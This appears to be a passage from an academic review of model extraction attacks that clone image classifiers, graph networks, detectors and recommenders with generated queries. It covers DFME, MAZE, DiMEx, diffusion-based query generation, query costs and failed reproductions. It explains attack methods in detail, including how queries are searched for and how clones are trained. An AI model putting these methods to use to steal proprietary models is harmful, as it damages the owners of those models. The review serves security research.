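Researchers in knowledge distillation study almost the same problem when the teacher is a black box and few images are available. In *Black-box Few-shot Knowledge Distillation*, Nguyen, Gupta and colleagues (2022) expanded a small unlabelled set in two ways. They used MixUp, which blends two images pixel by pixel and can produce many blends, since 100 images form 4,950 pairs. They also trained a conditional variational auto-encoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and can decode new numbers into new images.

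They deliberately made images unlike the originals because a method that starts from a handful of real images has to add variety. MAZE-PD instead tries to make its images more like the real ones, which helps because MAZE's generator starts from patterns that don't resemble anything.

*Improving Diversity in Black-box Few-shot Knowledge Distillation* (2026) again uses the Wasserstein approach. It trains a generator on a small set of labelled images, then trains the student on the real and generated images together. MAZE-PD instead keeps updating its generator as the clone learns, and never trains the clone on the real images.

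A few real inputs may matter even more for other kinds of data. *GraphIP-Bench* (2026) tested attacks on graph neural networks. The strongest attacks that relied on real data worked almost as well when they lacked either the items' features or the links between items, but performed far worse when they lacked both. Data-free attacks could still match these real-data attacks on graphs where the artificial queries covered the classes well.

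Some attackers have plenty of images but can make very few queries. *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (2025) considers an attacker who has a large unlabelled collection and receives only hard labels from the target. The attack doesn't use a generator. The attacker sends a small part of the collection to the target, trains one model on the labelled images alone, and uses that model to guide the clone, which also learns from the unsent images. The target's labels may be of limited use because the images differ from those it was trained on.

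## What do pre-trained image generators change?

An attacker without suitable images can download a generator already trained on public photographs. MAZE, DFME and the two-clone attacks instead start with a generator that has random weights, so its first images look like noise and the clone learns very little from the target's answers to them. *DiMEx* calls this the "cold start" problem and illustrates it with a generator that wastes roughly its first 2,000 queries.

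Those queries are 0.01% of the 20 million that DFME used on CIFAR-10. Skipping them would barely reduce the number needed for a near-complete copy, but it matters a lot to someone limited to a few thousand queries. With its published settings, DFME uses 1,792 queries per round, so 2,000 queries would allow only one update to the generator.

A pre-trained generator may also save queries later in the attack. DFME's generator can learn which shapes and textures are useful only from the target's answers, whereas a pre-trained generator produces realistic ones from the start.

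### From adversarial networks to diffusion models

In 2020, Barbalau, Cosma and colleagues presented Black-Box Ripper, which gets its images from a generative adversarial network. Hondru and Ionescu (2023) describe in *Towards Few-Call Model Stealing via Active Self-Paced Knowledge Distillation* how it improves these images with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the images that the target classifies most confidently and varies them at random. Checking each image takes a query to the target, and Black-Box Ripper does not limit the number of queries.

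QUDA, a 2023 attack by Lin and colleagues, also starts from a pre-trained generative adversarial network. Oliynyk and colleagues warn that pre-trained generators usually suit only particular tasks, so an attacker can't count on finding a useful one for every target. Text-to-image diffusion models cover a much wider range of subjects, and the attacker can ask for a subject by name.

A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. During training, its developers add a little random noise to a photograph at each of many steps until only noise is left, and a neural network learns to predict the noise in each version. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and works backwards. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks*, give the rule for one backward step:

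$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, e)\right) + \sigma_t\,\xi$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$, $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of the noise in it, and $e$ is a numerical encoding of the text prompt. The number $\alpha_t$, slightly below 1, sets how much of the image remained after step $t$ of adding noise, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is the product of these numbers up to that step. The last term adds a little fresh noise $\xi$. A *latent* diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, runs these steps on a compressed version of the image, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the compressed version has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers.

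### How DiMEx searches for queries

The attack in *DiMEx* (January 2026) leaves Stable Diffusion's weights unchanged and searches its latent space, the set of all possible values for those 16,384 numbers. It looks for points whose images produce the most uncertain predictions from the target, measured by the entropy of the target's probabilities.

The target supplies no gradients and every test uses a query, so the attack uses *Bayesian optimisation*, a way of finding the highest value of a function in few tests. A statistical model called a *Gaussian process* uses the results so far to predict the entropy at untested points, with an uncertainty for each prediction. Suppose the attacker varies a single number $\theta$. The Gaussian process predicts an entropy of 1.2 ± 0.05 at $\theta = 3$, close to an earlier test, and 0.8 ± 0.6 at $\theta = 6$, far from any. A common rule adds the uncertainty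 to the prediction, which favours points where either is high. The sums here are 1.25 and 1.4, so the attacker tests $\theta = 6$ next.

With 16,384 numbers to vary, a few hundred tests would leave almost the whole space unexplored. *DiMEx* therefore uses *random embedding Bayesian optimisation*, or REMBO. The attacker searches over a short list of numbers $\theta$ and converts it to a full latent vector with a fixed random matrix $A$:

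$$z = A\theta$$

The short list can be enough if only a few directions in the latent space affect the entropy. Suppose the latent space has two numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and only $z_1$ affects the entropy. If $A$ is the column (0.8, 0.6), the attacker varies one number, $\theta$, and tests the points $(0.8\theta, 0.6\theta)$. Setting $\theta = z_1/0.8$ reaches any value of $z_1$, so a search along this line can find the highest entropy without covering the plane. The same reasoning applies in 16,384 dimensions if $\theta$ contains at least as many numbers as there are directions that affect the entropy. *DiMEx* offers no evidence that Stable Diffusion's latent space meets this condition.

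The attack repeats five steps until the query budget runs out:

1. The Gaussian process picks a promising $\theta$, and the attacker computes $z = A\theta$.
2. The attacker makes a "cloud" of slightly different latent vectors by adding small random changes to $z$.
3. Stable Diffusion turns the cloud into images.
4. The attacker sends the images to the target and stores the answers.
5. The attacker calculates the entropy of the target's answer at $z$ and updates the Gaussian process.

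The attacker then trains the clone on the stored pairs. The clouds are meant to show the clone how the target's answers change around an uncertain point, which a single image can't do. The paper also proposes a defence that looks for signs of this step-by-step search.

The search shouldn't work in the hard-label setting that *DiMEx* emphasises. A label alone amounts to a probability of 1 for one class, which has an entropy of 0 whatever the image. The Gaussian process would get the same result from every test, so it couldn't guide the search. The paper doesn't explain what replaces the target's probabilities. It also doesn't mention a text prompt, so it is unclear how the attack gets a general-purpose generator to produce house numbers.

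### What is 52.1% agreement worth?

DiMEx's headline result is 52.1% agreement (the same measure as fidelity) with an SVHN classifier after 2,000 hard-label queries. The table compares DiMEx with DFME and with Knockoff Nets, which queried the target model with real photographs from ImageNet. All figures are percentages for hard labels. STL-10 contains 96×96-pixel photographs of objects in ten classes.

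| Target's task | Knockoff Nets, 2,000 queries | DFME, 2,000 | DiMEx, 2,000 | Knockoff Nets, 100,000 queries | DFME, 100,000 | DiMEx, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 45.2 | 35.6 | 52.1 | 91.2 | 94.1 | 92.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.4 | 25.1 | 41.5 | 79.2 | 85.2 | 83.1 |
| GTSRB | 42.1 | 38.2 | 55.4 | 96.8 | 97.2 | 96.1 |
| STL-10 | 41.5 | 12.4 | 45.2 | 81.2 | 79.4 | 80.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 55.0 | 40.0 | 59.4 |

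A clone with 52.1% agreement gives a different answer from the target on nearly half of the test images. If the target is 96% accurate, the clone can be at most about 56% accurate, since it can be right only where it agrees with the target or where the target is wrong. That is too inaccurate for a commercial digit reader. Truong and colleagues' SVHN clone was 95.2% accurate after 2 million queries, a thousand times as many as the 52.1% clone used.

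A poor copy might still help an attacker prepare adversarial examples, as it did for Zhang and colleagues. But *DiMEx* doesn't test whether adversarial examples made with its clones also fool the original model, so how useful the clones would be for this is unknown.

DiMEx's lead shrinks as the query budget grows. With 100,000 queries, DFME had overtaken it on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, although DiMEx stayed ahead on CIFAR-100. The shrinking lead would make sense if DiMEx's main benefit is a better start.

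The results that *DiMEx* reports for DFME are hard to reconcile with earlier work. In *DiMEx*, DFME reaches 85.2% agreement on CIFAR-10 after 100,000 hard-label queries, but Beetham and colleagues got only 68.40% accuracy from it with 20 million. The target models in *DiMEx* started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, which may have made them easier to copy, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a difference. The size of DiMEx's lead over DFME is uncertain until someone repeats the comparison.

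It is also unclear how much the search contributes, because *DiMEx* does not report a test that sends the target random Stable Diffusion images without any search. Soft labels provide some indirect evidence, since they give the search real entropies. At 2,000 queries on CIFAR-10, switching from hard to soft labels raised DiMEx's agreement by 16.8 points, to 58.3%, compared with gains of 8.4 points for DFME and 5.8 for Knockoff Nets. The search may therefore help when the target returns probabilities, while the hard-label results probably depend more on the generator's realistic images.

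### Asking for images by class name

*DiMEx* describes itself as the first extraction attack to use latent diffusion models, but Hondru and Ionescu had published one in 2023. Their attack puts each class name into a prompt, such as "A photo of a dog", and generates as many images as the target's training set contained, which is 5,000 per class for CIFAR-10. The attacker can send only a few of these images to the target, so the method has to choose which to send and make use of the rest.

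It chooses images with *active learning*, in which the model in training helps to select the examples that get labels. The clone converts every generated image into a list of internal features and sorts the images into classes. For each class, the attacker calculates the average of the features, $\mu_c$, and picks an image with features $s$ with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\Delta(s, \mu_c)}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

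where $\Delta$ is the distance between the two and $\sigma$ is set to 17. Images near the average are the most likely to go to the target. DiMEx and QEDG do the opposite and look for images near a boundary. Hondru and Ionescu avoid unusual images because the target is more likely to mislabel them, and they take equal numbers from each class to keep the selection varied.

After training on the target's answers, the clone helps label the remaining images. Each one gets a *pseudo-label* based on the five labelled images with the most similar features. The attacker discards an image if its pseudo-label contradicts the class name in its prompt, which happens about 2% of the time, then trains the clone on everything left. The cycle normally runs three times.

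The next table shows the results for a CIFAR-10 target, averaged over five runs. For comparison, Hondru and Ionescu also trained a clone without querying the target, using the same number of generated images and taking the labels from the class names in the prompts.

| Images per class | Total queries in the attack | Agreement with target, full attack (%) | Agreement with target, class names only (%) |
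|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 26.56 | 7.72 |
| 8 | 80 | 43.14 | 8.10 |
| 64 | 640 | 54.08 | 10.65 |
| 512 | 5,120 | 61.90 | 37.52 |
| 4,096 | 40,960 | 75.37 | 52.68 |

Hondru and Ionescu conclude that the target's answers are necessary. For small query budgets, though, the comparison within each row understates how well a clone can do without queries. With 64 images per class, the clone that made no queries trained on 640 images, while the full attack also used tens of thousands of images with pseudo-labels. Generating more images takes computing time but no queries, so an attacker who never contacted the target could use all of them and reach 52.68%. Compared with that figure, the first 640 queries improved the result by less than two points, and 40,960 queries improved it by nearly 23.

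Much of what the clone learned with few queries therefore came from public images and class names rather than from the target. An owner might reasonably question whether such a clone counts as stolen. The same doubt applies to any attack that uses a pre-trained generator and reports a modest result without comparing it to a clone trained without querying the target.

The selection and pseudo-labels helped most at small query budgets. In a test with smaller networks, the two together raised agreement from 29.4% to 43.7% with 8 queries per class, but only from 66.3% to 67.8% with 4,096. Real photographs were still competitive. When Stable Diffusion supplied the generated images, Knockoff Nets with CIFAR-100 photographs did better than the new attack between 32 and 1,024 queries per class. The new attack beat Black-Box Ripper in all seven comparisons, each at equal query budgets.

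All the clones in these experiments, including those for the rival attacks, started from weights pre-trained on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of real labelled photographs. This makes the comparison fair, but every result is higher than it would have been if the clones had started from random weights.

### Generated images with added noise

Ye and colleagues used far more queries than Hondru and Ionescu's smallest budgets and got much closer to their target. They asked Stable Diffusion XL for a single object of each class "in a realistic style, with a clear background", and kept only the images to which the target gave the intended label. They then picked an image from each class and added increasing amounts of random noise to it. At each noise level, they sent a batch of noisy copies to the target, kept the batch if every copy still got the right label, and stopped if any did not. Finally,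 they removed images for which the target's output was more than three standard deviations from the average.

For CIFAR-10, the attack used 250 generated images and 6,000 noisy ones per class, or 62,500 in total. The number of queries was somewhat higher, because the target also had to label images that the attacker discarded. The clone's accuracy was 82.6%, against 88.7% for the target and 85.3% for a copy trained on the target's own training images. The clone and target agreed on 83.7% of test images.

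That is a normalised accuracy of 0.93. DFME reached 0.92 with 20 million queries, about 300 times as many. Ye and colleagues attacked a less accurate network, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it is the best evidence here that a pre-trained generator can save a large share of the queries without producing a poor copy. Saving queries this way takes computing time, and generating the 2,500 CIFAR-10 images took about ten hours on a specialised chip.

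In a separate test, accuracy was 80.6% with the noisy copies and 67.2% without them. Accuracy also rose from 71.5% with 150 generated images per class to 82.3% with 300. Switching to another image generator, Openjourney, gave 81.8%, so the attack doesn't seem to depend on one product.

In this attack, the target mainly filters images. An image enters the clone's training set only if the target's label matches the class name in the prompt. Ye and colleagues argue that the filter still passes on the target's biases, because it removes the images that the target gets wrong. That is plausible, but a clone would have difficulty reproducing mistakes that were left out of its training data. Ye and colleagues did not train a clone on the unfiltered images, which would have shown how much the target contributed.

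### What if the generator has never seen the subject?

Hondru and Ionescu assume that the attacker knows what each class means. Ye and colleagues assume this too, and consider it reasonable because companies usually tell customers what a model's answers stand for. DFME needs only the number of classes, because its generator never uses their names.

Knowing the class names may not be enough in specialised fields. *Stealix* gives the example of EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset. Stable Diffusion's images, made from hand-written descriptions, looked unlike the target's data, so the stolen copy performed worse. CIFAR-10 photographs also made poor queries for this target.

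*Stealix* describes an attack that needs one real image per class but no class names or hand-written prompts. It starts each prompt at random and adjusts it with a public model that compares text with pictures. The adjustment moves the prompt closer to the real image and to generated images that the target puts in the right class, and away from those it puts in other classes. In one example, the early pictures for the class "bottle" also contain a pool, which the adjustment removes. A genetic algorithm then keeps the prompts whose images most often get the right label and uses them to produce the next set. With small budgets, the method improved the clone's accuracy by up to 22.2% over attacks that used class names or hand-written prompts.

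Other tests provide limited evidence about unfamiliar subjects. Ye and colleagues built a dataset from videos that they assumed the generator had never seen, including some they filmed of cats. Their clone reached 86.1% accuracy, which suggests that the generator doesn't need to have seen the exact pictures. But the test doesn't show whether the generator can handle a subject missing from its training data, because the classes were cats, dogs and birds, which are among the most common subjects in public photographs.

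Their skin-cancer result is a better test of a specialised subject. The clone reached 90.1% accuracy against 92.3% for the target, but the task has only two classes, and a clone trained on pure noise already reached 82.3%. The generator therefore added about eight points, compared with 44 on CIFAR-10, where their noise clone reached 38.3%.

Hondru and Ionescu used the *Fréchet inception distance* to measure how closely generated images matched real ones. It compares the statistics of features that a standard network extracts from two sets of images, and a lower distance means a closer match. The distance was 30.58 for food and 35.75 for the best CIFAR-10 set, but 173.53 for facial expressions. The attack still did better than competing methods on facial expressions, so a poor match doesn't rule out stealing. But the high distance shows that a generator can produce images unlike the target's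 data even for a subject as common as faces.

The five target models in *DiMEx* recognised house numbers, road signs and everyday objects. The paper argues that surrogate photographs fail in medical and industrial imaging, but it does not test its own attack there. A generator trained on public images probably has the same weakness, since it can only draw on what those images contain. That would reduce the threat to owners with unusual data, whose models are often the most worth stealing.

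### The dispute over "data-free"

Attacks with pre-trained generators are "data-free" in the looser sense, which covers only the clone's training, but not in the strict sense. Oliynyk and colleagues give reasons for using each meaning. The case for the strict meaning is that an attacker who needs unrelated photographs to train a generator needs the same data as one who sends those photographs straight to the target. Calling only the first attack data-free would wrongly suggest that the two attacks require different data.

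Oliynyk and colleagues chose the looser meaning because many attacks that never query real images rely on a public generator, and so use real images indirectly. That indirect use could equally be a reason to choose the strict meaning. They present their choice as a suggestion and accept that there are reasonable arguments for others.

The looser rule proved hard to apply. Their classification counts QUDA and the attack by Hondru and Ionescu as data-free but lists Black-Box Ripper among attacks that use unrelated real images, although all three make their training images with a generator.

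The attacks also differ in what else they need:

| Attack | Generator at the start | Needs class names? | Other real images involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | Untrained | No | None |
| DiMEx | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | No prompt described | None |
| Hondru and Ionescu | GLIDE, Stable Diffusion 2 or SDXL | Yes | Tiny ImageNet, to pre-train the clone |
| Ye and colleagues | Stable Diffusion XL | Yes | None |
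| Stealix | Public text-to-image model | No | One per class |

Only DFME is data-free in the strict sense. Sanyal and colleagues put "data-free" in their title, but their main method trains its generator with public photographs, and artificial shapes are the alternative. On CIFAR-10 with hard labels, the photographs gave about 7.5 points more accuracy than the shapes. Readers could quote the higher figure as the data-free result under the looser definition, but only the lower one under the strict definition.

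Oliynyk and colleagues recommend comparing attacks only when the attackers have the same knowledge. They sort attacks into 24 groups by the attacker's data, the form of the target's answers and whether the clone shares the target's architecture. They argue that access to pre-trained models also affects an attack's strength, but leave it out of the classification because papers often don't report it. As a result, an attack that starts with Stable Diffusion can share a group with one that starts with random weights. If the first needs fewer queries, the reason could be a better method or just a better generator.

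## Do the published results hold up outside the original experiments?

Other researchers have rerun the best-known data-free attacks with mixed success. Truong and colleagues tried to reproduce MAZE from its paper after its developers, Kariyappa and colleagues, declined to share their code. Their best CIFAR-10 clone was 45.6% accurate, about half the 89.85% reported in the original paper.

The two experiments differed in ways that exaggerate the gap. Truong and colleagues stopped at 20 million queries, whereas the original attack used 30 million and had not reached a normalised accuracy of 0.90 by 20 million. They also attacked a larger, more accurate network. But these differences probably don't fully explain why their clone's normalised accuracy was only 0.48.

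In the rerun on SVHN, the clone reached 91.1% accuracy, a normalised accuracy of 0.95, with 2 million queries. Kariyappa and colleagues had needed about 5 million to reach that level. The new code therefore probably had no major error, although SVHN is an easy test, as the noise attacks showed.

DFME has a similar history, even though its code is public. These are the CIFAR-10 results from four groups that used soft labels:

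| Who reported the result | Queries (millions) | Clone's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | 20 | 88.1 |
| Truong and colleagues | 30 | 89.9 |
| Beetham and colleagues | 20 | 88.1 |
| *MEGEX* (2021) | 20 | about 81 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 30 | 59.09 |

The attack seems to work when other researchers run it. Beetham and colleagues got 95.33% on SVHN, where the original paper reported 95.2%. Their CIFAR-10 figure is identical to the original, so they may have copied it from that paper.

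Nguyen and colleagues used the same network designs as the original experiment, and their target was almost exactly as accurate as the original. Their clone averaged only 56.97% over the last quarter of the run, so the low result wasn't caused by stopping at a bad moment in an attack whose accuracy swings up and down. On SVHN, they got 86.25% with twice the original number of queries. But on CIFAR-100, their 24.26% was close to the 26.46% that Beetham and colleagues got, so whatever went wrong did not affect every task equally.

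One possible cause is the generator's learning rate, which sets the size of each change to its weights. Truong and colleagues started at 0.0005. Nguyen and colleagues give a starting rate of 0.1 in their general description of the attacks and no separate value for DFME. If they used 0.1 for DFME too, the generator's steps would have been 200 times as large, which could easily have ruined its training. Even the correct value is uncertain, since Rosenthal and colleagues list 0.0001 as DFME's setting.

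### A mismatch in pixel values

Input scaling is one possible reason for DisGUIDE's weaker results in the same comparison, and it may have hurt DFME too. The generators produce pixel values from −1 to 1, but Nguyen and colleagues did not scale the target's training images in any of their reruns. They say the DisGUIDE researchers had scaled the images, though that step is not in the DisGUIDE paper.

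Suppose a target model was trained on images in which black is 0, mid-grey is 0.5 and white is 1. A generator that works from −1 to 1 uses 0 for mid-grey, but 0 means black in the target's training images. The darker half of the generator's range consists of negative values, which never occur in those images. The target still returns an answer for such inputs, so much of the clone's training uses values that it will never receive from a real photograph.

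The scaling mismatch could explain part of the poor results. Without scaling, DisGUIDE's hard-label accuracy was about 6 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 12 points lower on CIFAR-100 than in the original paper. DFME lost about 31 points on CIFAR-10, so scaling could explain the whole loss only if DFME were much more sensitive to it than DisGUIDE. DisGUIDE also reached 95.40% on SVHN without scaling, so a mismatch doesn't always do much harm. Repeating each attack with only the scaling changed would settle the question, but neither group reports such a test.

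Leaving the images unscaled is a fair test for a model that accepts raw numbers, since an attacker may not know the required range. But a service that accepts ordinary image files has to scale the pixels itself, so an attacker could avoid the problem by saving each generated image as a file.

Both disappointing reruns came from researchers presenting a rival attack, who had more reason to tune their own method carefully than somebody else's. The same problem may explain the very poor FashionMNIST result that Hong and colleagues got from DFME. Beating a rerun of an old attack is therefore weaker evidence of progress than beating its best published result on the same target.

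### What the query counts leave out

A published query count normally covers one run with settings already chosen. Searching for those settings can take far more queries than the attack itself. To choose how many old queries DisGUIDE should store, Rosenthal and colleagues tested five sizes with four runs each, at 8 million queries per run. Testing this one setting took 160 million queries, eight times the budget of their main soft-label experiment, and the setting made little difference.

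The researchers could query their own target for free. An attacker could do something similar by training a classifier on public data, tuning the attack on that classifier, and using the same settings against the real target. But the best settings for the real target may be different. DisGUIDE used different settings even for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and an attacker may not know which public dataset the private task resembles.

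Some attackers also use the target to label a validation set, images set aside to check the clone's progress. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend counting those queries in the budget. They add that the price of all the queries still excludes the cost of training the clone and finding a suitable architecture. For small images, the computing is modest. One 8-million-query run of DisGUIDE took about 11 hours on the researchers' server.

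### What the queries would cost

Rosenthal and colleagues estimate that 20 million queries could cost up to $100,000, citing the 2016 paper by Tramèr and colleagues. That works out at half a cent per query. The table applies the same rate to other attacks:

| Attack | Target's task | Clone's accuracy (%) | Queries | Cost at half a cent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, with Stable Diffusion XL | CIFAR-10 | 82.6 | 62,500 | $313 |
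| DFME | SVHN | 95.2 | 2 million | $10,000 |
| DisGUIDE, soft labels | CIFAR-10 | 88.1 | 3.13 million | $15,650 |
| DisGUIDE, hard labels | CIFAR-10 | 87.93 | 8 million | $40,000 |
| DFME | CIFAR-10 | 88.1 | 20 million | $100,000 |
| MAZE | CIFAR-10 | 89.85 | 30 million | $150,000 |

The rate is ten years old and was an upper estimate, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the dollar amounts. At an assumed price of a tenth of a cent per query, DFME's CIFAR-10 attack would cost $20,000.

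Rosenthal and colleagues argue that a bill of $100,000 defeats the purpose of stealing a model. This is true of a CIFAR-10 classifier, since anyone can download the training images and train a better one, but the bill might be worth paying for a model built on data that nobody else has. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed way of estimating what it costs to create a model from scratch, so it is hard to compare that cost with the cost of stealing one. Attackers also avoid the bill when the target runs on a device they own.

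Another way to judge the number of queries is to compare it with the size of the target's training set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 20 million queries amount to 400 per image. Oliynyk and colleagues found that attacks using real images mostly sent between 0.01 and 1 query per training image, while data-free attacks typically sent at least 100. But DFME's attack on SVHN used only about 27, and DisGUIDE matched DFME's CIFAR-10 accuracy with about 63.

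Few owners may allow the millions of queries that some attacks need. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey of AI models in practical use, most of which outsiders could not query at all. Unlimited access was the second most common answer, while some owners allowed fewer than 1,000 queries or even fewer than 100. Attacks that need millions of queries therefore mainly threaten owners who allow unlimited access.

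### Forty-seven papers, mostly on small images

The review by Oliynyk and colleagues covers all kinds of attack that train a clone of an image classifier, with or without real data. Of the 47 papers it reviews, 45 include a target model trained on CIFAR-10, MNIST or FashionMNIST. More than 20 datasets appear across the papers, but most papers use only two or four.

Results on rather easy datasets, such as images of digits or clothing, don't always carry over to harder ones. For example, Oliynyk and colleagues report that a noise-based attack by Milli and colleagues works on MNIST classifiers but fails on CIFAR-10.

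The targets are also similar to one another. Twenty papers attack ResNet-34, a convolutional network, and many of the rest attack older or smaller convolutional networks. None of the 47 papers attacks a vision transformer, although transformers are among the most accurate CIFAR-10 classifiers. The review also found no attacks on EfficientNet or BigTransfer, two advanced convolutional designs. A data-free attack might work just as well on these networks, but the papers provide no evidence either way.

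Many papers don't report fidelity, so readers can't tell how closely the clone reproduces the target's mistakes. Only 7 of the 47 papers state whether the target started from pre-trained weights, and only 18 state this for the clone. If both started from the same public weights, the clone had an advantage that the query count doesn't reflect.

Even complete results are often impossible to compare, because the attackers had different advantages. When Oliynyk and colleagues sorted the papers into their 24 groups by what the attacker knows, no group had more than 11 papers. A quarter of the groups were empty, and more than half contained three papers or fewer. The sorting involved some judgement, since most papers don't define the attacker's knowledge explicitly, and a few define it one way and then test something else.

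Researchers have good reason to keep using the same small datasets, because a new attack needs to be tested on the same target as the old ones. Oliynyk and colleagues accept this and recommend testing on both familiar and harder targets. They also ask researchers to publish negative results. A failed reproduction tends to appear only as a low number in a comparison table in a paper on another attack, as happened with both MAZE and DFME.

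### Larger photographs

Oliynyk and colleagues call it an open question whether data-free attacks would work on complex, high-resolution images, and they doubt that the attacks are currently a practical threat there. The few results on images larger than CIFAR-10's don't settle the question. In tests by Vo and colleagues, the clones did poorly on Tiny ImageNet. *DiMEx* reports a better result for DFME on STL-10, but the comparison it comes from is in doubt.

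The gradient estimates in MAZE and DFME should get worse as images grow. If an image has $d$ values and the attacker nudges it in $m$ random directions, the angle $\phi$ between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly given by

$$\cos\phi \approx \sqrt{\frac{m}{d}}$$

when $m$ is much smaller than $d$. A standard ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. To keep the same angle that MAZE gets from 10 directions, an attacker would need 490, and each round would take 63,488 queries instead of 2,048. DFME's success with one direction suggests that such accuracy may be unnecessary. Two-clone attacks avoid the problem altogether.

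The clone still has to learn a harder task. The usual 1,000-class version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images. If an attack needed 400 queries per training image, as DFME did on CIFAR-10, it would need about 512 million queries, which would cost about $2.6 million at the 2016 rate. Nobody knows whether the ratio would stay the same. The generator might also struggle with 1,000 classes, as Do and colleagues found in distillation.

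### Graph networks

The most detailed results for another kind of data come from graph neural networks. Each item in a graph, called a node, has its own features and links to other nodes. A node might be a scientific paper, with its words as features and its citations as links. *Unveiling the Secrets without Data* (Zhuang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes StealGNN, an attack that generates whole graphs from random noise.

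A graph generator has to produce features for every node and decide which nodes to link. Links are hard to optimize with gradient methods because a link either exists or doesn't, so it can't be changed by a small amount. To avoid this problem, Zhuang and colleagues generated the features first and worked out the links from them. One version linked nodes with similar features, and another used a second network to choose the links.

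They also tried three ways of training the generator, all used before in attacks on images. The first used forward differences along two random directions as well as the clone's own gradients. The second relied on a single clone, and the third rewarded the generator when two clones disagreed, as DisGUIDE does. The table shows the results of the third method, with links chosen by the second network, against a graph convolutional network, a common type of target. Accuracies are percentages averaged over five runs.

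| Graph | Nodes | Target | Clone, untrained generator | Clone, trained generator | Clone, real training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,485 | 80.61 | 69.83 | 81.28 | 81.09 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 76.76 | 62.78 | 76.85 | 77.06 |
| A-Computers | 13,381 | 80.63 | 51.14 | 70.21 | 79.50 |
| OGB-Arxiv | 169,343 | 66.75 | 49.73 | 62.87 | 63.51 |

On three of the four graphs, generated data was nearly as good as the real training data. On the fourth, a graph of products called A-Computers, the clone scored about 10 points below the target. Fidelity, the share of test nodes on which the clone agreed with the target, was 93.79% on Cora and 83.64% on A-Computers, but lower on OGB-Arxiv, at 80.81%.

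The clone's small lead over the target on Cora and Pubmed doesn't mean much, because these targets had learned from only 20 labelled nodes per class. Zhuang and colleagues also trained stronger targets on 60% of each graph's nodes. Clones of these targets reached 88.14% on Cora, just below the target's 88.72%, and 78.35% on A-Computers, about 7 points below the target.

Noise alone already worked well on Cora, as it did on SVHN, so training the generator added only about 11 points. In the version with forward differences, a clone trained on nodes with no links between them reached 80.67% on Cora, and choosing the links with a network raised this only to 80.91%. The attack may therefore have copied how the target uses a node's features more than how it uses the graph. The three training methods also gave similar results on Cora, between 80.9% and 81.3%.

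Query counts can be misleading when compared across different kinds of data. Zhuang and colleagues set StealGNN's total at 100 queries, compared with DFME's 20 million, but each StealGNN query is a training round with two generator updates and five clone updates, and the target labels whole graphs rather than single images. *Dagger*, which presents a competing attack, describes StealGNN as needing a massive query budget and heavy computation, and as unstable to train. On Cora, however, the final accuracies look stable, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points across the five runs in the table.

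The attack can also copy models that predict whether two nodes are linked. The two-clone version reached 90.65% on Cora, compared with 89.68% for the target, and 87.48% on A-Computers, compared with 93.84% for the target. The link-prediction experiments ran out of memory on OGB-Arxiv, the largest graph.

### Object detectors, recommenders and intrusion detection

An object detector returns a class and a bounding box for each object in a picture, so a clone has to learn positions as well as labels. *Data-Free Model Extraction Attacks in the Context of Object Detection* (2023) extends the generator-based approach to this task. Generated images may be less useful here than for an ordinary classifier. A classifier assigns a class to every input, even a meaningless pattern, but a detector can return no objects, which gives the clone very little to learn from.

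Results with real images suggest that choosing queries is the main difficulty. *MEAOD* (2023) describes an attack on object detectors in which the clone reached over 70% of the target's accuracy. The clone performed only slightly worse when its architecture differed from the target's, and good query images mattered more than knowing the architecture. This puts a data-free attacker at a disadvantage, because they have no such images.

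A recommender system suggests items to people based on what they have bought, watched or clicked on. *Data-Free Model Extraction for Black-box Recommender Systems via Graph Convolutions* describes an attack in which a generator invents these interactions. Against LightGCN, a recommender based on a graph network, the attack did 17.4% better than an earlier one that needed real data, though this figure doesn't measure how closely the copy matched the target. The copy's architecture mattered more than it did for object detectors. Graph-based copies worked best, and the wrong design could fit the invented interactions too closely and then do badly on real ones.

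There is little evidence that data-free stealing works on intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic. *FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) discusses the theft of detectors that protect power grids. A thief could use the copy to find malicious traffic that would get past the original. But the paper's experiments used MAZE and DisGUIDE against a CIFAR-10 image classifier with 85.03% accuracy, and it leaves tests on real intrusion data for later. The results on images may not carry over, because an intrusion detector often returns only "attack" or "benign", which is at most one bit of information per query. The generator would also have to produce valid network traffic, whereas almost any grid of pixel values is a valid image.

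For tables of records, such as customer data, an attacker may need a substitute for real examples. Rosenthal and colleagues mention a 2021 attack by Tasumi and colleagues that uses publicly known statistics about the data. An attacker who knows the typical range and spread of each column has less information than one with real records, but more than DFME's attacker starts with.

### Do trained generators help to copy language models?

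Generators of this kind seem to play little part in copying language models. An attacker who wants to copy an image classifier may have no suitable photographs, but prompts for a language model are easy to get. People can write them, collect them from public sources, or ask another language model to produce thousands more. A model that writes prompts is a generator in the ordinary sense, but unlike those in MAZE and DFME, it doesn't usually learn from the disagreement between the target and the clone.

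Training a text generator in that way would also be harder. Text consists of separate words or word fragments, so an attacker can't change a sentence by 0.001 and measure the effect. Gradients from a clone also don't pass directly through the choice of a word. Zhuang and colleagues faced the same difficulty with the links in a graph.

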